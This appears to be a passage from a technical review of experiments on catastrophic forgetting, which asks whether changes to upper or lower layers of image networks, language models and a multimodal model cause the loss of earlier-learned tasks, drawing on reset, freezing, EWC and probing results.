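Ramasesh and colleagues used VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image networks. In the main experiment, each network learned to classify photographs into five classes, then into five others. Each task had its own output head. Training on the second task left the first head unchanged, so the loss of accuracy on the first task came from changes to the layers beneath.

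After training a model on the second task, researchers reset its top stage (a block of layers) to its weights from the end of the first task, then the top two stages, and so on. They also did this starting from the bottom stage. Resetting upper stages restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the same number of lower stages.

This is stronger evidence than a CKA score. The old upper stages worked well with the new lower ones, so the lower stages must still have supplied the information in roughly the form the upper stages needed. In these networks, changes to the upper weights caused most of the behavioural forgetting.

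Two related experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues add less evidence than they seem to. In one, they gave each task its own copy of the upper stages, and separating two stages was enough to prevent much of the forgetting. But the first task then runs on new lower stages and old upper ones, the same combination that a reset from the top produces. In the other, they froze the lower stages while training on the second task, and the network learned that task almost as well. This shows that the second task did not need new lower stages, but they did not measure accuracy on the first task.

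They also tested how much information about the first task remained, by training a linear classifier on the hidden states of all layers together.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network's accuracy after the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear classifier after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
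| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

For ResNet and VGG, the classifier came within about one percentage point of the network's original accuracy. Classifiers trained on the features of untrained networks did much worse, so the classifier's own training cannot explain most of its success. A network trained only on the second task would be a stricter baseline, because features that distinguish dogs from horses may also help distinguish cats from deer.

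The classifier could use every layer, so its accuracy does not show how much information the top layers retained. Before the second task, it gave most weight to the final layers, and afterwards it relied more on earlier ones. Ramasesh and colleagues see this as further evidence that the upper layers were affected most. That is plausible, but the weights also depend on the scale of the hidden states, which training can change.

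The 2021 version of the work by Ramasesh and colleagues makes a stronger claim, that the second task erases the first from the upper layers. They compared the main directions in which two sets of hidden states vary:

subspace similarity = ‖VᵀU‖² / k

The columns of V and U are the k directions of greatest variation in each set. The score is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other. After the second task, the upper layers' hidden states for the old images varied along nearly the same directions as those for the new images. These directions differed considerably from the ones along which the old images' hidden states had varied before.

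They call this "subspace erasure", but the measure does not show that information disappeared. For ResNet, k was only 3. Those three directions were enough to cover 80% of the variation in the final layer, but the other directions could still have carried information about the old classes. Davari and colleagues found that newly trained probes on a similar network lost only a little accuracy in the top layers.

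Ramasesh and colleagues also froze the lower stages as they were after training on the second task, reset the upper stages, and retrained those on the first task. Retraining only the last couple of stages restored almost all the original accuracy, and some networks exceeded it. The lower stages had therefore kept useful information, although some of the recovered accuracy may come from relearning, since the retraining used labels from the first task.

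### Does preventing forgetting require stable upper layers?

If changes in the upper layers cause forgetting, methods that reduce forgetting might work by keeping those layers stable. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this with replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. EWC lets a network change, but adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the old task:

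loss = loss on the new task + (λ / 2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how much the weight matters. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability the network gives to the right answer, measured on examples from the old task. Ramasesh and colleagues found that 200 examples were enough to estimate Fᵢ. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.1. If F is 100 for one weight and 1 for the other, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.005.

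Both methods reduced forgetting. They also raised CKA between the old and new hidden states, especially in the upper layers. But those layers had changed most without the methods, so anything that limited change in general would probably have had its largest effect there. The result therefore doesn't show that stabilising the upper layers reduced the forgetting.

With replay, the old and new tasks came to use separate directions in the upper layers, while with EWC they continued to share many directions. Forgetting can therefore fall whether or not the tasks share directions in these layers.

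The rotated-feature experiment from the previous section shows that the top weights need not stay stable. But it kept the features of the old images fixed, so it does not show that a network can tolerate drift in the hidden states those weights take as input.

### Invented biographies

The image networks were small and learned their tasks from scratch. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* tests a language model that has already stored many facts. The experimenters invented 200,000 people and gave each a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. For example, Curtis Chase Emley was born in Elk Grove on May 28, 1952, and works for HP in Palo Alto. They chose every detail at random except the place of work, which depends on the employer, so the model could not infer most of one person's details from another's.

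The first fine-tuning, on questions such as "What is the birth city of Curtis Chase Emley?", taught the model a question format but no new facts. The second used the same kinds of questions about people the model had never read about, so it had to learn the answers during that fine-tuning.

Accuracy on the original questions then collapsed within 150 steps, although the format had not changed. One possible reason is that the first fine-tuning trained the model to retrieve stored facts. The model had no stored facts about the new people, so the first updates on them may have counteracted that training.

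Retraining on half the original questions restored nearly all the lost accuracy on the other half. The experimenters measured the fall by the average probability of the first token of the right answer, but counted only complete answers when measuring the recovery. This difference probably doesn't exaggerate the recovery, since complete answers are usually harder to get right. However, the retraining took much longer than the collapse. At the batch size used for fine-tuning, one pass over half the questions takes at least 3,000 steps.

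The experimenters trace the collapse to the bottom layers, partly because the main direction of the hidden states seemed to shift there first. But this shift is a poor measure of forgetting. The later steps nearly reversed the shift from the first 150 steps, so the main direction was almost the same at the end of the second fine-tuning as at the start. Yet accuracy on the original questions was only about 20% at the end by the first-token measure.

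Measurements of the weights have a similar problem. In the first 150 steps, the weights moved within nearly the same space as during the first fine-tuning, which suggests that these steps were undoing that fine-tuning. Later updates went in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers and the input embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token). But accuracy had already collapsed, so these updates cannot have caused the initial collapse.

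The freezing experiments are better evidence. The table shows accuracy after the second fine-tuning. Each model with frozen layers also had frozen input embeddings. "Stopped early" means the checkpoint is from soon after accuracy on the new questions passed 99%.

| Method | Original questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| EWC | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
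| Bottom 8 layers frozen, stopped early | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

The model still learned the new answers with some layers frozen, so the main objection to Pandey's comparison of LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning does not apply here. Changes to the lower layers must have contributed to the collapse. But even the best frozen model recovered only about 37% of the lost accuracy, so changes to the unfrozen layers were enough to cause most of the loss.

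Freezing the bottom layers also fixed more than half of the model's parameters, and the table has no run that froze as many parameters higher up. The table therefore does not show that the lower layers contributed more to the forgetting than the upper ones. The mathematical argument for freezing the bottom layers does not show this either, because in the simplified residual model, freezing a given number of layers lowers the limit on drift by the same amount wherever those layers are.

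Freezing more layers slowed the initial collapse but led to more forgetting late in training. Perhaps the few unfrozen layers had to change more to store the new facts.

EWC had helped in the image networks but did little here. When the experimenters made the penalty ten times as strong, accuracy on the new questions fell to 94.4%, and accuracy on the original ones was only 9.3%. They suggest that EWC's importance scores did not mark the bottom layers as critical. Alternatively, very small weight changes may have stopped the model from using what it had learned, as in the artificial-grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues.

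The experimenters also tried freezing on existing benchmarks. TRACE is a sequence of eight tasks that includes question answering, code and mathematics. In ZSRE and Concept-1K, a model learns new answers in ten rounds. The scores are averages over all the tasks at the end of training.

| Frozen layers, counted from the bottom | TRACE | ZSRE | Concept-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 62.5 | 36.0 |
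| 2, after the first task | 48.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| 3, from the start | 53.2 | 53.8 | 33.7 |
| 6, from the start | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.3 |

Freezing three layers from the start worked best on TRACE, but the other two scores were worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The experimenters attribute this to new facts requiring more flexibility in the lower layers. Since the scores combine learning and forgetting, they don't show how much of each difference comes from better retention.

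### Training the first 23 layers or the last five

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, split a model by depth and trained each part separately. They used LLaVA-OneVision, which converts an image into vectors and passes them to a 28-layer language model along with the text. They trained it to identify birds, count objects, answer medical questions, read text in photographs and tell the time from clocks, in that order. After each task, they tested it on eight other benchmarks to measure how much general ability it had lost.

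They first measured how much each layer contributed to the change in the model's output. For each layer, they took the difference between the updates that the original and fine-tuned models add to the hidden state, then applied the output head to that difference. The last four or five layers accounted for most of the change, and the final two contributed the most.

This method cannot show which weights caused the forgetting, because changes in the lower layers also alter what the upper layers add. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained only the first 23 layers of one model and only the last five of another.

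Training only the first 23 layers taught the new tasks about as well as training the whole model, and sometimes better. It also caused much less forgetting, particularly after the counting task. Training only the last five layers caused little forgetting, but the model learned little of the new tasks.

The model with its last five layers frozen forgot less without learning less, which is good evidence that changes to the upper weights contribute to behavioural forgetting. The result from training only the last five layers is hard to interpret. That model may have forgotten little because it had learned little, or because less than a fifth of its layers could change. A fairer comparison would train five layers at a different depth in each of several models, until all the models had learned the new tasks equally well. Pandey's results also suggest that upper layers can cause forgetting by themselves,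 since training only BERT's top layer and output head still caused a lot of forgetting.

Much of the forgetting in this experiment was a change in how the model answered. When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole model, including the part that processes images, its average score on the eight benchmarks fell from about 76% to 63% after the counting task. It then rose to 74% after the medical task, without any training on the benchmarks. After the counting task, one version captioned a picture of footwear "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It still recognised the boots and their colours, but responded to the caption request as if it were a counting question. Across checkpoints and training methods, models that gave more probability to number words in captions tended to score lower on the benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.84).

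Which part of each layer was trained also mattered. The feed-forward part of a layer has two matrices that detect features in the hidden state and a third, the down projection, that writes the result back. Zhu and colleagues compared training different parts of all 28 layers, averaging over three task orders.

| Parts of the language model that could change | Gain on each new task | Change on the eight benchmarks |
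|---|---|---|
| All attention and feed-forward parts | +31.8 points | −23.3 points |
| Feed-forward parts | +31.1 points | −15.7 points |
| Feed-forward parts except the down projection | +30.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Attention parts | +24.9 points | −0.6 points |

Freezing the down projections prevented most of the forgetting caused by feed-forward training, even though every layer could still change. Freezing them helped less in two other models, reducing forgetting from 16.3 to 8.7 points in one and from 10.9 to 4.6 points in the other. If changes to the upper layers are harmful, it may be mainly because they alter the weights that write to the hidden state.

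### A mismatch between lower and upper layers?

The table compares the three sets of experiments. A dash means that the results above do not include that kind of test.

| | Where change is visible | Effect of resetting | Effect of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks | Mostly in the upper stages | Old upper stages restore much of the first task | Freezing lower stages barely hinders the second task |
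| Invented biographies | Seems to start in the bottom layers | – | Freezing lower layers raises old accuracy from 11% to 44% |
| Images and text | Mostly in the last four or five layers | – | Freezing the last five layers greatly reduces forgetting |

Forgetting may often result from a mismatch between lower and upper layers. Fine-tuning may change how the lower layers encode information, or which encodings the upper layers can use. The model would then fail at the old task even if neither part had lost much information. This is an inference from the experiments as a group, and none of those described here tests it directly.

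If this explanation is right, retraining one part of the network to fit the other should help. Results from the image networks support this, since retrained upper stages worked well with the new lower ones. The biography model also recovered after retraining, but that retraining could change every layer, so the result does not show which part adapted.

Freezing either part might also help, because it gives the other part something fixed to adapt to. With the last five layers frozen, the lower layers can succeed at a new task only by producing hidden states that the old upper layers can use. This could explain why freezing the upper layers helped in one experiment and freezing the lower layers helped in another. But training on the new task does not force the lower layers to keep producing usable hidden states for old inputs, so freezing one part does not guarantee that the two parts will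 still match on those inputs.

Freezing one part of a model can also fail to reduce forgetting at all. When Zheng and colleagues froze all of Pythia-410M's layers, the model forgot as much as it did without freezing, because the harmful change was in the output head. Likewise, resetting the lower stages of the image networks had little effect because the upper stages had changed more.

A mismatch also cannot explain every loss. After BERT was trained on QQP, even a newly trained probe could barely detect word order at the last layer, so retraining the output head alone would probably not have helped. The upper layers might have been able to recover the information from lower layers, but layer 7 had also lost some of it.

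A more direct test would use two checkpoints of one language model, saved before and after it was trained on a new task. Experimenters could split the model at several depths, join the lower layers of each checkpoint to the upper layers of the other, and test both combinations on the old task. If accuracy recovered with the old upper layers but not with the old lower layers, changes to the upper weights would be the main cause of the forgetting. The opposite result would mean that changes to the lower weights were the main cause. If neither combination restored accuracy, newly trained probes at the split could test whether the new lower layers still carried the information needed for the old task.
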